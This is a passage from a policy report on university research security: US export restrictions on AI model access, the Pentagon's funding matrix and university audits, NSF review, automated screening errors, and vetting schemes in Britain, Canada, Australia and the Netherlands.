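American and foreign researchers at universities both lost access to the two models for about two and a half weeks. A future letter could affect the two groups differently if the company has found a way to check nationality by then. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A university with a campus-wide subscription would have to apply such controls to thousands of students, many of whom it has never had reason to sort by citizenship.

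The fundamental research exclusion would be of little use to researchers working with a restricted commercial model. It covers what research produces, and the researchers bring the model in from outside, like the borrowed source code in the radar project. A group could plan to publish every finding about the model and still have to keep its foreign members from using it. Those members could read the paper and discuss the results, but they could not run the experiments unless the university obtained a licence or a court accepted that access is not an export.

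The exemption of 26 June gives academics little reason to expect special treatment. Anthropic described the organisations approved for Mythos 5 as ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which few university groups do. A centre that tests models for the government might persuade officials to add it to a list of approved organisations. It would still have to consider the models' output, because some safety tests can generate controlled information even when the model is unrestricted.

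### The budget office's proposal

Two weeks before the letter, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets common terms for federal grants, proposed a much broader restriction on working with foreigners. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would forbid researchers to spend federal award money on collaborations with "covered" foreign countries or entities. The ban would apply to joint research, travel and a project's share of the university's overheads. An agency head could make an exception after finding that the work posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest. Universities could still pay for such collaborations with other money.

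The list of countries could be long, since it would include foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern" and countries under sanctions or national security restrictions. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official now at the campaign group Stand Up for Science, said that even allies might qualify, because the Biden administration had placed semiconductor restrictions on 17 EU countries. He also predicted that universities would avoid foreign partners rather than ask for exceptions (Zhang, 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*).

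OMB argues for consistency. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for bilateral work with China, unless Congress specifically authorises it. OMB reasons that Congress has already recognised the risk at some agencies, and that one rule for all of them would protect security better than different rules at different agencies. It included overheads so that nobody could use accounting to get round the ban. This is partly reasonable, since a Chinese military university can learn as much from one agency's project as from another's. But the Wolf Amendment is a weak precedent because it concerns one country and only bilateral work, whereas OMB's ban would also apply to large consortia. Stand Up for Science warned that a single Chinese participant could force American grant-holders to leave a project with hundreds of other members. OMB's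 explanation of the section also gives no example of a grant-funded collaboration that leaked anything, although OMB had access to the House committee's counts of joint papers.

Stand Up for Science also objected that the ban would "disqualify" grant-funded research from the fundamental research exclusion. The reasoning is that section 734.8 defines fundamental research as work for which researchers have accepted no restrictions for national security reasons, and that anyone who took a grant on OMB's terms would be accepting one. If this is right, foreign students on ordinary federal grants, including those from countries the ban doesn't cover, could be in the same position as the student in the radar project after the contract changed.

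The regulation gives this argument some support, but less than the objectors suggest. The examples of national security controls in BIS's note include limits on which categories of people may take part, and a ban on certain foreign partners resembles such a limit. But the note also preserves the exclusion for researchers who satisfy the controls and remain free to publish, and the section on collaborations would not give anyone a veto over papers. The risk looks greater under the ITAR, whose definition has no similar provision. BIS and the State Department could settle the matter by stating that the ban would not affect the exclusion. Until they did, cautious university lawyers would probably base their advice on the possibility that it would.

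The Federation of American Scientists recommended dropping the ban or, failing that, requiring researchers to disclose foreign collaborations, using the definition of a risky foreign entity that Congress adopted in 2022. Officials could then judge each partnership, though they would need enough staff and expertise to do it well. Most of the opposition was to the proposal as a whole, which would also let political appointees overrule peer reviewers and let agencies end grants when their priorities changed. OMB received almost half a million comments, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). That total reflects the strength of feeling about federal grants in general and is weak evidence of what people think of the rule on foreign partners.

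A temporary funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 bars OMB from finalising the proposed rule, or a similar one, until 11 December. The law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), but those were also votes to keep the government open. Unless Congress renews the block, OMB can publish a final rule once it has finished with the comments. Such a rule generally could not take effect for at least another 30 days, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. Senator Susan Collins and some House Democrats support extending the block.

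Individual agencies may not wait for OMB. NSF had planned to align its grant rules with the proposal but backed down in November, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. AIBS, an association of biologists, warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies, and it wants Congress to state explicitly that the block applies to them too.

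## How do US funders vet the researchers they pay?

A university that has dealt with export law must still satisfy its research funders. US funding agencies examine researchers' foreign posts, money and collaborators, even when they plan to publish all their findings.

### The memorandum and the 2022 law

President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021. It directed funding agencies to make researchers disclose their other posts, their other research support and any foreign talent programmes they take part in, when they apply and while the award lasts. It also required universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme, covering areas such as cybersecurity and foreign travel. Most of the large agencies now share a common set of disclosure forms. In *Research Security* (2026), the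 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that university officials said these forms had made disclosure clearer and less burdensome.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went beyond disclosure by barring agencies from funding a project while one of its main researchers is in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. A programme counts as malign only if it offers the researcher something of value for certain acts or commitments, and if its sponsor is in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or on a Pentagon list. An honorary title or a free trip counts as something of value. The acts and commitments include passing on unpublished American work without permission, recruiting colleagues, hiding the arrangement from an employer, and signing a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. A well-paid summer post in Shanghai with no such conditions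 is not malign in law, though the researcher must still disclose it.

The act also requires agencies to vet researchers without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin. A funder is supposed to ignore nationality, although it matters a great deal under export law. A Chinese citizen with no post or funding in China should have little trouble, while an American-born professor with a part-time job in Wuhan may have a lot.

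### The Pentagon's matrix

Pentagon offices that pay for fundamental research apply these rules with a table called the decision matrix. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued the current version in March. Officials use it on proposals they have already picked for possible funding. The matrix uses the 1985 directive's definition of fundamental research.

Officials check "covered individuals", meaning people who contribute significantly to the design or execution of a project and are essential to its success. The university decides who they are. They include lead investigators but probably not most students. Officials look at four factors for each one.

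| Factor | The Pentagon may not fund the project if | The Pentagon requires mitigation if, in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | the researcher is taking part in a malign programme | the researcher took part in one, or published with a co-author who did |
| Funding | (no ban) | the researcher received money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from a "foreign entity of concern" |
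| Patents | (no ban) | a patent application for US-funded work went to one of those countries before the US, or to another foreign country first without disclosure; or the researcher shares a patent with someone at a listed entity |
| Listed entities | the proposal includes research with a listed entity or its employees, or money for them | the researcher held a post at a listed entity, or published with a co-author who has one |

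A project passes without conditions if officials find none of these ties. If they find one that calls for mitigation, the funding office decides case by case what the university must do. The Pentagon has already asked universities to explain researchers' affiliations and to take measures concerning co-authors at listed institutions, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells. GAO found that individual Pentagon offices were writing their own supplements to suit their missions and tolerance for risk, so two offices could treat the same professor differently.

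Hogan Lovells notes two large changes from the 2025 matrix. The look-back period fell from ten years to five, which helps researchers who left a Chinese post some time ago. But the number of lists rose from four to 13, and some of the additions have little to do with research, such as the communications regulator's list of telecommunications equipment and a list of companies that officials link to forced labour in Xinjiang. A tie to one of those companies is weak evidence that an American laboratory is leaking research, though it may be objectionable for other reasons.

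The most important list for universities is the Section 1286 list, which the Pentagon compiles specifically to protect research it funds. The current version, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, has 130 entries. About two-thirds are Chinese, a quarter are Russian and the rest are Iranian. Many are military academies that few American professors would work with. Others are large civilian institutions that publish a lot of AI research, such as Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua University, one of China's strongest in AI, appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy. The list doesn't include reasons for individual entries, so a university can't tell from it whether a particular department led to the listing.

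The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year bars the Pentagon from paying a university for fundamental research in collaboration with an institution on this list. An assistant secretary may waive the ban for an individual grant or contract in the interests of national security. Under its own policy, the Pentagon extended the ban to the other 12 lists and to research that uses equipment from any listed entity. While Congress was negotiating the act, AAU, the association of leading research universities, supported extending the research security policy from the previous year's act. A joint statement on AAU's website opposed a House proposal, the SAFE Research Act, as "problematically broad" and a duplicate of existing rules.

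### One co-author, two proposals

A computer science professor applies to the US Navy for funding to study why image classifiers fail. In 2023 she published a paper with a postdoctoral researcher in Zurich who is now a lecturer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He is not part of the new project.

The professor's proposal needs mitigation, even though her paper had no connection with a listed institution when she wrote it. Officials check co-authors against the lists in force at the time of the review. According to the matrix's notes, co-authorship helps give a full picture of a project's risks but is not a sufficient reason to refuse funding. The Navy might ask her to explain her relationship with the co-author, and perhaps to tell her university before she works with him again.

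If she wants his help on the new project and names him in the proposal, the Pentagon cannot fund that work without a waiver, even if he is unpaid and they publish every result. She would need no mitigation if the paper dated from 2020 and she had not worked with him since, because it would fall outside the look-back period. She would probably also need none if he had moved to Tsinghua's computer science department, provided it was on none of the other lists.

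The ban is easy to apply, because the proposal shows whom she plans to work with. The rule on past co-authors is harder, because a university preparing for it must find out where all of a professor's recent co-authors work now. Hogan Lovells calls this "a real challenge", since papers often have many international authors, some of whom contributed very little. It is also unclear what mitigation can achieve for an old paper that anyone can read, since her former colleague already knows whatever he learned in 2023. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that past co-authors often still work together, and that it wants to know about the relationship before it pays for new work.

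The matrix may also miss short-term visitors from restricted institutions, who worried Xueying Han of Digital Science, because the Pentagon checks them only if the university decides that the project depends on them. The matrix's definition of an affiliation excludes undergraduate and graduate students, so a doctorate from Beihang University does not count as a tie to Beihang, but a postdoctoral post there does. This spares many young researchers suspicion over where they studied. However, the Pentagon therefore mainly vets professors, while students and visitors often do the day-to-day work and know the unpublished details.

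### How NSF reviews proposals

NSF, which funds far more open AI research than classified work, has moved more slowly. In June 2024 it announced a review process called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024) reported that NSF planned to start with proposals in quantum information science and then extend the process to other sensitive fields, including AI and machine learning. In January 2026 GAO still described TRUST as a pilot.

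NSF's research security staff analyse proposals and flag possible concerns. They may ask the university for more information. A team of five or six people from across the agency then decides whether the project needs a mitigation plan, which NSF negotiates with the university. NSF officials told GAO that such plans could involve extra certifications, training, travel restrictions or removing someone from the project.

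NSF considers many of the same things as the Pentagon's matrix. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* lists foreign research support, talent programmes, restricted organisations and incomplete disclosures. But NSF also considers what the research could be used for. The Pentagon's four factors concern only the researcher's ties, so a professor who studies abstract learning theory and one who studies drone swarms would raise the same concerns if they had the same co-authors. At NSF, the professor who studies drone swarms could face more questions.

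NSF's approach is more sensible in principle, because a tie to a foreign military university matters more if the work has military value. But it is hard to carry out, especially for AI. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), NSF's Rebecca Keiser said that some cases were obvious, such as a quantum computer that could break standard encryption. For much of the early-stage research that NSF funds, the possible applications are less tangible. A better way to train neural networks could help almost any military system, so officials who flagged every such method would flag most of the field.

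This flexibility leaves researchers unsure what to expect. GAO found that NSF had not specified its risk factors, its levels of risk or when it would act, and was handling mitigation ad hoc. NSF officials replied that the pilot had not yet given them enough information to write such rules. GAO thought interim rules would make the pilot more informative. George Washington University's *GW Federal Update (August 13)* reports that in August 2026 NSF proposed adding research security and disclosure requirements to its general award rules and giving itself wider powers to change or end awards. Together with NSF's softened plan to restrict collaboration with listed entities, the proposal would bring the agency closer to the Pentagon's method.

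### Appeals and the risk of bias

A professor who disagrees with a funder usually can't appeal alone. The university applies for and receives the grant, so it normally answers the agency's questions. The Pentagon lets universities appeal a mitigation decision to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. NSF had not developed an appeals process for its pilot and expected to rely on its ordinary ones. Several people told GAO that universities may put their relationship with the funder ahead of defending an employee. This seems plausible, since a university may have hundreds of other awards from the same agency.

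GAO also examined whether agencies complied with the 2022 law's ban on discrimination. None of the five largest funders had assessed whether its safeguards worked. Only the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had demographic data that GAO could analyse. China was involved in 570 of the 657 allegations of improper foreign influence that NIH had recorded by November 2024, and most of the researchers in these cases were Asian. But GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation.

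GAO's result is mildly reassuring, because if NIH had been pursuing Asian researchers on thinner evidence, more of their cases would probably have come to nothing. It isn't conclusive, because NIH itself decided what counted as serious, and its data can't show how many violations it would have found among researchers nobody reported. Neither the Pentagon nor NSF plans to collect demographic data for its reviews, so outsiders can't repeat even this limited test on them.

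### The audits at 30 universities

The Pentagon applies its matrix to one proposal at a time, but on 17 August 2026 it ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships. These are the audits whose results Peck reported in October. Each university had to review its academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with successors to Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. They also had to assess whether these ties had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and to end "problematic partnerships". Universities that did not report back by 31 August risked losing their eligibility for future federal research funding.

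The recipients ranged from Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins to Portland State University and the University of Delaware. The Pentagon did not explain how it chose them. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* warned that losing Pentagon money could close entire research groups or departments. A university facing that risk had little reason to argue over a partnership of modest value, even if it doubted the evidence.

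The American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Its vice president, Sarah Spreitzer, said the council had helped create the first version of the list during Trump's first term, and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) reports that she feared the government would hold universities liable for partnerships that predated the list. Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) argued that the "steady erosion" of research ties was harming both the United States and China. Some universities were more diplomatic. In its *Department of War communication*, the University of Illinois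 Urbana-Champaign promised a coordinated review and a response to the Pentagon, while defending "transparent and secure" international collaboration.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supported the order. He said that universities which repeatedly ignored basic security guidelines "should face real consequences", ClearanceJobs reported. His view has some basis, because the Pentagon had published the list well before it ordered the audits, so universities that kept partnerships with listed institutions had been warned.

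In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt fully with the listed relationships it had identified. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), which summarises the official release. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) describes these as relationships that universities had ended or would end. The Pentagon praised seven universities, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin.

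The figure shows that the threat worked, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the partnerships were. More than 80 actions at 30 universities is fewer than three each on average, which gives some support to Spreitzer's claim that most universities had already withdrawn. The total also includes precautionary terminations of ties with organisations not on the list, and it could count ending a student exchange the same as ending a joint weapons laboratory. The announcement left out how many of the partnerships involved research, how many used Pentagon money, and whether any audit had found leaked technology.

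The Pentagon praised universities for going beyond "minimum compliance". A university that hopes to avoid the next audit now has a reason to end lawful partnerships with unlisted institutions as a precaution, but it can't know how many it would need to end. The Pentagon said it would keep updating the list and assess universities that kept problematic ties.

### Automated screening

The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2025 that the department had not asked for enough staff to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards. Two people were doing the job, according to C4ISRNET (2026), a defence technology news site that covered the declassified report. About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspectors sampled lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had also failed to check each year,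 as required, whether researchers on existing projects had joined a banned talent programme.

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI office to look for automated tools that could vet researchers and keep monitoring them. The directive also created a shared database of risk reviews and annual spot checks of awards, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Civilian agencies are taking similar steps. Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the Transportation Department is using AI to search for links between research grant applicants and foreign adversaries.

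Computers can do part of this work well. David Cattler, who led the agency that screens people for security clearances, told C4ISRNET that automation helps analysts find important cases among many, often duplicated alerts. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter safeguards, would use AI for laborious tasks such as comparing disclosure forms with blacklists. Both want people to check the results, and Stoff adds that computers can't detect every harmful tie.

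Even comparing names is difficult. The Section 1286 list prints "Xi'an Jiatong University" for Xi'an Jiaotong University and "Hangzhao" for Hangzhou, so a program that looked for exact English matches would miss both. It also gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University, but a separate university has that name, and a program that took the entry literally would wrongly flag people there. Matching the list's Chinese, Russian and Persian names would prevent some of these mistakes, but many researchers give their affiliations only in English.

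The best-documented errors come from the House committee, which used AI tools in its report on some 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners. University representatives told C4ISRNET that the report had named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper on transistors by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper only cited work that the US military had funded. The transistor error shows that software can easily confuse a citation with a grant, but two mistakes in a report of this size aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and the universities had an interest in finding them.

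Toby Smith of AAU said that investigators in earlier prosecutions of academics had mistakenly treated co-authorship as proof of direct contact and old ties as current ones. A tool that relies on publication records could repeat these errors on a much larger scale. The Pentagon replied that its tools support human experts. But it does not disclose the criteria or weights it uses in threat assessments, so a researcher can read the matrix and still not know why a program has flagged them.

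### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a funder screens 2,000 researchers, four of whom are secretly passing work to a foreign state. The numbers here are invented. The screening tool catches three of the four. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,996 people, or about 100. The funder now has 103 flags, of which three are correct. The fourth real case is among the 1,897 people the tool cleared.

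This tool correctly clears about 95% of innocent researchers, yet about 97% of its flags are false alarms. Innocent researchers outnumber guilty ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than there are real cases. Catching the fourth case would hardly change the result, since only four flags in 104 would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help much more, because there would be only about 20 false alarms and three flags in 23 would be correct.

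Human review also helps, up to a point. If reviewers were as accurate as the tool and made their mistakes independently of it, they would confirm about seven of the 103 flags, and about two of those would be real cases. They would also dismiss one of the three real cases the tool had caught. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer who reads the same publication record may misread it in the same way.

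The arithmetic applies to hidden threats, which are presumably rare. It is less of a problem when officials only want to know whether someone has held a post at a listed university, because such posts are much more common than spying and officials can often check for them on a CV. It becomes a problem again when officials treat the post as a sign of a hidden threat.

How much harm false alarms do depends on how funders respond to a flag. If they email a professor to ask about an old co-author, sending 100 unnecessary emails may be justified to find three people who are passing on research. But if a flag leads to a lost grant or a university investigation, 100 innocent people are harmed, and their employers may drop foreign partners to avoid another flag. As written, the matrix is closer to the first case, since most of its flags call for mitigation rather than refusal.

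The Pentagon could replace the invented numbers with real ones. Its investigations of flagged researchers would show how many flags were correct. Its annual spot checks could give a rough estimate of how many cases the screening misses, if officials chose some of the awards at random from those that had passed. Because real cases are so rare, officials would have to check a great many awards for that estimate to be useful.

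## How do other governments vet researchers?

Governments differ in what triggers vetting, which determines whom officials examine. The Pentagon's matrix covers a researcher's ties but not citizenship, whereas Britain starts with citizenship. Canada, like the Pentagon, considers current posts and funding. Australia and the Netherlands now focus on the technology itself.

Suppose two people apply to join a university machine-learning laboratory. One is an Indian citizen who has never worked with a military institution. The other is a French citizen with an unpaid post at the Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university that does a lot of military research. In Britain, the Indian applicant may need security clearance, but the French applicant does not. In Canada, the laboratory could lose a federal grant if it took on the French applicant, while the Indian applicant's nationality would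 not matter. Australia's export rules would apply only if the job involved technology on the control list.

### Britain's clearance scheme

Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which is meant to keep knowledge of advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction from reaching the wrong people. Citizens of 38 countries are exempt, including all EU members, the United States, Japan and Singapore, according to the FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. Other postgraduates and researchers need a certificate if their subject is on the scheme's list. In a January 2026 Commons debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, the MP Wendy Chamberlain named AI among the subjects that can require one.

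The scheme partly fills a gap in British export law, which has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. British controls mostly apply when technology leaves the country. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that they cover transfers within Britain only when the purpose is a weapon of mass destruction. Britain therefore vets people before they join a laboratory and does little to regulate what colleagues tell them afterwards.

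Applicants describe their project, list their past studies, jobs, publications and source of funding, and name two referees. On most study and work routes, they need the certificate before they can apply for a visa. The certificate covers only the project they described, so a student who changes supervisor must apply again.

Some of the exemptions are hard to defend on security grounds. A university researcher on a Skilled Worker visa needs a certificate, but a colleague of the same nationality on the same project does not if they hold a Global Talent visa, the route for leaders in a field. This presumably helps universities recruit senior people, but a senior researcher is likely to learn more from the project than a junior one. Dual nationals also need no certificate if they hold a passport from an exempt country.

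In 2025 the FCDO approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, or 4.5% of those it decided. The rate was 4.0% for students and 7.3% for researchers. The government doesn't explain the difference. Researchers may work on more sensitive problems, or may have longer records in which officials can find a reason for refusal. Refusals have probably become more common. The FCDO said it refused about 3% of applications in 2024, and the 2025 rate would be nearer 4% if it included the thousands of applications that never reached a decision.

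A refused applicant can appeal by emailing the team that runs the scheme. The FCDO's guidance mentions no independent body to hear appeals. The applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same subject at the same university, but may apply immediately to a different university.

### Delays in Britain

The government responds to complaints about delay by saying that the FCDO processes 98% of applications within 30 working days. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), the FCDO received 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, and 670 took longer than that. Yet the FCDO tells applicants to expect "at least" 30 working days, and the University of York warns recruits that a decision can take up to five months.

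These statements are compatible if a few cases take a very long time. Chamberlain, whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, described waits of up to six months there and said that a tenth of the university's ATAS students had their start dates affected. That is much more than 2%, but a decision can meet the official standard and still come too late for the start of term. She estimated thousands of delays nationally. The official count doesn't support thousands of late decisions, but it doesn't measure how many on-time decisions disrupted a project.

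Long cases affect universities most because grants have fixed dates. The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive universities, told Chamberlain that some applicants had gone to other countries and that companies had left university projects when they could not wait. These reports come from institutions that want a faster service, and Chamberlain gave no totals. She also said that when her staff telephoned the FCDO about a Syrian academic whose father had died, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was. The minister replied that officials had completed the case within 14 days of learning the circumstances.

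Applications to the Academic Technology Approval Scheme roughly doubled, from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025. The government promised to sort applications faster and add staff for complex ones. But a minister wrote six days after the debate that the government saw no need for a new service standard (Parallel Parliament, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, 2026).

ATAS checks people, and British universities must also decide which foreign partners to work with. Since March 2022 they have been able to consult a government advice service, described in the UK Government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found the wider system too slow and said it was forcing cautious universities to give up "potentially valuable" collaborations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats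 ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026). The committee's report, *China and the UK economy* (2026), published on 2 November, calls for more resources for research security and for the government to specify which kinds of economic engagement with China are off limits, which need safeguards and which are freely open.

The MPs' complaint matters for openness as much as for security. If a university can't get an answer about a partner before a funding deadline, the safe choice is to refuse, so it will turn away some harmless partners along with the dangerous ones. A faster service could help universities accept more harmless partners and fewer dangerous ones without changing any rule.

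In November 2025 a minister said that a forthcoming Research Security Strategy would "for the first time" present one coordinated view of the government's policy (Parallel Parliament, *Research*, 2025). The science department was leading the work, but the government abolished that department in July 2026 (Dabboor, *Newsline Research Security*, 2026). In late September, *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (Times Higher Education, 2026) still called the strategy "upcoming".

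### Canada's two lists

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern took effect on 1 May 2024. It combines a list of sensitive research areas with a list of foreign institutions. The federal funding agencies will not support a project that aims to advance a listed technology if a researcher on the grant holds a post at a listed institution or receives money or other support from one. A historian with a post at a listed university can therefore still win a grant, as can an AI researcher with a post at an unlisted one.

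AI is one of the listed areas, but the policy distinguishes between advancing a technology and using it. It would cover a team designing a better image classifier, but not a team using an existing classifier to count birds. This distinction avoids much of the difficulty NSF has in deciding which early-stage AI research is sensitive, though the policy probably still covers most AI work in a computer science department.

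The first list named 103 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Researchers check the list themselves and certify that they have no ties to those institutions, so most applicants don't wait for an individual clearance. The rule is less strict than the Pentagon's because it covers only current ties. A professor who has left a listed university can apply, whereas the Pentagon may ask for mitigation for five years afterwards. A researcher with a current tie can become eligible again by ending it.

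A self-declaration is more likely to catch honest people than someone secretly working for a foreign military, who has a strong reason to lie on the form. The policy can still deter researchers from taking such posts openly, and a false declaration gives the agency grounds to act if it finds out later.

### Australia's export law and grant refusals

Australia has moved closer to American export law. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, with penalties applying from March 2025. The defence department decides on permits before the transfer. A refused applicant can ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, a stronger right than ATAS offers.

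The law does not apply to fundamental research, which it defines much as the United States does. It also exempts citizens of about 25 friendly countries, so nationality still matters when a technology is controlled. The control list defines items by their technical specifications and does not include AI as a field, and a university group that publishes its methods would seldom need a permit.

A 2024 reform gave an independent board the power to approve most Australian Research Council grants, but the education minister can still block a grant on grounds of security, defence or international relations. On 14 May 2026 the minister, Jason Clare, told Parliament that he had blocked 13 grants. According to the jobs site AcademicJobs, six were for Discovery Projects, five for Linkage Projects and two for equipment and facilities. The site reports concerns about collaborations and dual-use technology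 but identifies none of the projects, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved AI.

The minister intervenes only after researchers have written the proposal and reviewers have assessed it. In 2026 the council published a research security framework to guide its own decisions, which may reveal concerns sooner.

Ministers can also end whole partnerships. Later in 2026 the foreign minister cancelled the Australian National University's agreement with Shandong University and the University of Queensland's agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They were the first university agreements that a minister had cancelled under a 2020 law on foreign arrangements, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australian Universities, and the Coming of Educational Counterintelligence*. China accused Australia of "overstretching the concept of national security". Some reports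 connected the decisions with China's detention of Australian academics. If that is right, the cancellations are weaker evidence that the research itself was leaking.

In the article, the legal scholars Sascha-Dominik Bachmann and Brendan Walker-Munro also describe a bill that would let ASIO, the domestic security agency, assess university agreements in secret. At present ASIO must tell a university when its advice is unfavourable. Under the bill it could advise the foreign minister without telling the university, which might then lose a partnership without learning why. The secrecy would protect ASIO's sources, but a university that doesn't know the reason can't correct a mistake or recognise the same problem in its next partner.

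### The EU recommendation and the Dutch bill

The Council of the European Union adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. The Council asked member states to develop national policies and advise universities, and asked funders to consider security risks before awarding grants. Universities would still make most decisions about their own partners. The Council wanted measures to be proportionate to the risk and not to single out countries. The European Commission had already named AI in 2023 as one of four technology areas with the most sensitive and immediate risks, alongside advanced semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology.

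A university in one EU member state may face a compulsory check that its partner in another does not. This is a particular problem in the EU, where researchers can move freely between countries and large grants often go to groups from several of them. A state with strict screening gains little if an applicant it rejects can join the same project in another country.

The Netherlands has gone furthest towards a compulsory national check. In 2025 its government held a public consultation on a knowledge security screening bill, which would require researchers and master's students to pass a government check before working with designated sensitive technologies. Because the requirement would depend on access to the technology, a student could join an ordinary machine-learning course without a check but need one later to work in a particular laboratory.

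Dutch legal history helps to explain why a government might base checks on technology rather than nationality. The Netherlands once barred Iranian citizens from certain nuclear-related courses and facilities unless they had an exemption, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the rule was unlawful discrimination. A check based on technology is easier to defend in court, but it requires more work from universities, which have to identify where the sensitive knowledge is. This is simple for a reactor but very hard for a general method of training neural networks, since the same code could be on the laptops of half the department.

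### What governments publish

Britain publishes more about ATAS outcomes than Australia does about its grant refusals, but too little for anyone to judge whether the scheme works. The totals in its annual report separate students from researchers but don't show how many refusals involved AI, why officials refused people, or how many appeals succeeded. The same report does show that officials upheld 87 of the 91 export licence refusals they reconsidered on appeal in 2025. A similar figure for ATAS appeals would reveal nothing about any individual.

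The government also refuses to release figures by nationality, and has given different reasons. In UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a minister said that the FCDO did not publish them because the scheme was "country-agnostic", even though it exempts 38 nationalities. In another answer, on Parallel Parliament, a minister cited national security. In *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, had accepted the security argument for withholding a breakdown of refusals, and a tribunal dismissed the appeal.

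The security argument has some merit, because a detailed breakdown could help a hostile state learn which kinds of applicant are approved. The argument is weaker for broad totals that are several years old. Without those totals, nobody outside government can check whether the scheme treats applicants from different countries consistently.

Canada publishes both of its lists, so researchers can usually predict the answer before they apply. That makes the rule fairer to individuals, but one can't tell from the lists whether the policy has prevented any loss of research. No country in this comparison publishes the data needed to settle that, such as how many refused applicants were later found to have hidden military ties.

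### Who pays

RUSI's *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, a 2026 commentary, argues that universities bear a disproportionate share of the burden of these systems, because they must interpret ambiguous guidance and pay for checks that serve national security. The author wants governments to state which fields are open for cooperation with China and which are restricted, so that universities can concentrate their checks on the restricted ones. Britain took a step in this direction in November 2025, when it chose four fields for cooperation: climate and environment, astronomy and planetary science, health, and agriculture.

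The commentary also recommends that security services share information that only they can obtain. It cites Japan, where ministries review foreign students and researchers through their visa applications. Members of a Japanese parliamentary committee complained in 2025 that at least 23 universities had students on Chinese state scholarships that required them to report their research to the Chinese government. A university would struggle to discover such a condition on its own. MPs on Britain's science committee have similarly asked for better information sharing, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*.

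The commentary does not estimate what the checks cost. The Russell Group's *Research security* (2024) gives an example of the workload, reporting that one university had reviewed 3,160 overseas collaborations since 2021. The group wants a government fund to pay for specialists and secure systems, and cites Canada, whose 2022 budget promised universities C$25 million a year for research security. Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026) records that a British minister announced £3 million in February 2026 to strengthen existing support. Divided equally among Britain's roughly 140 universities, that would be about £21,000 each, which would not pay for one full-time specialist.

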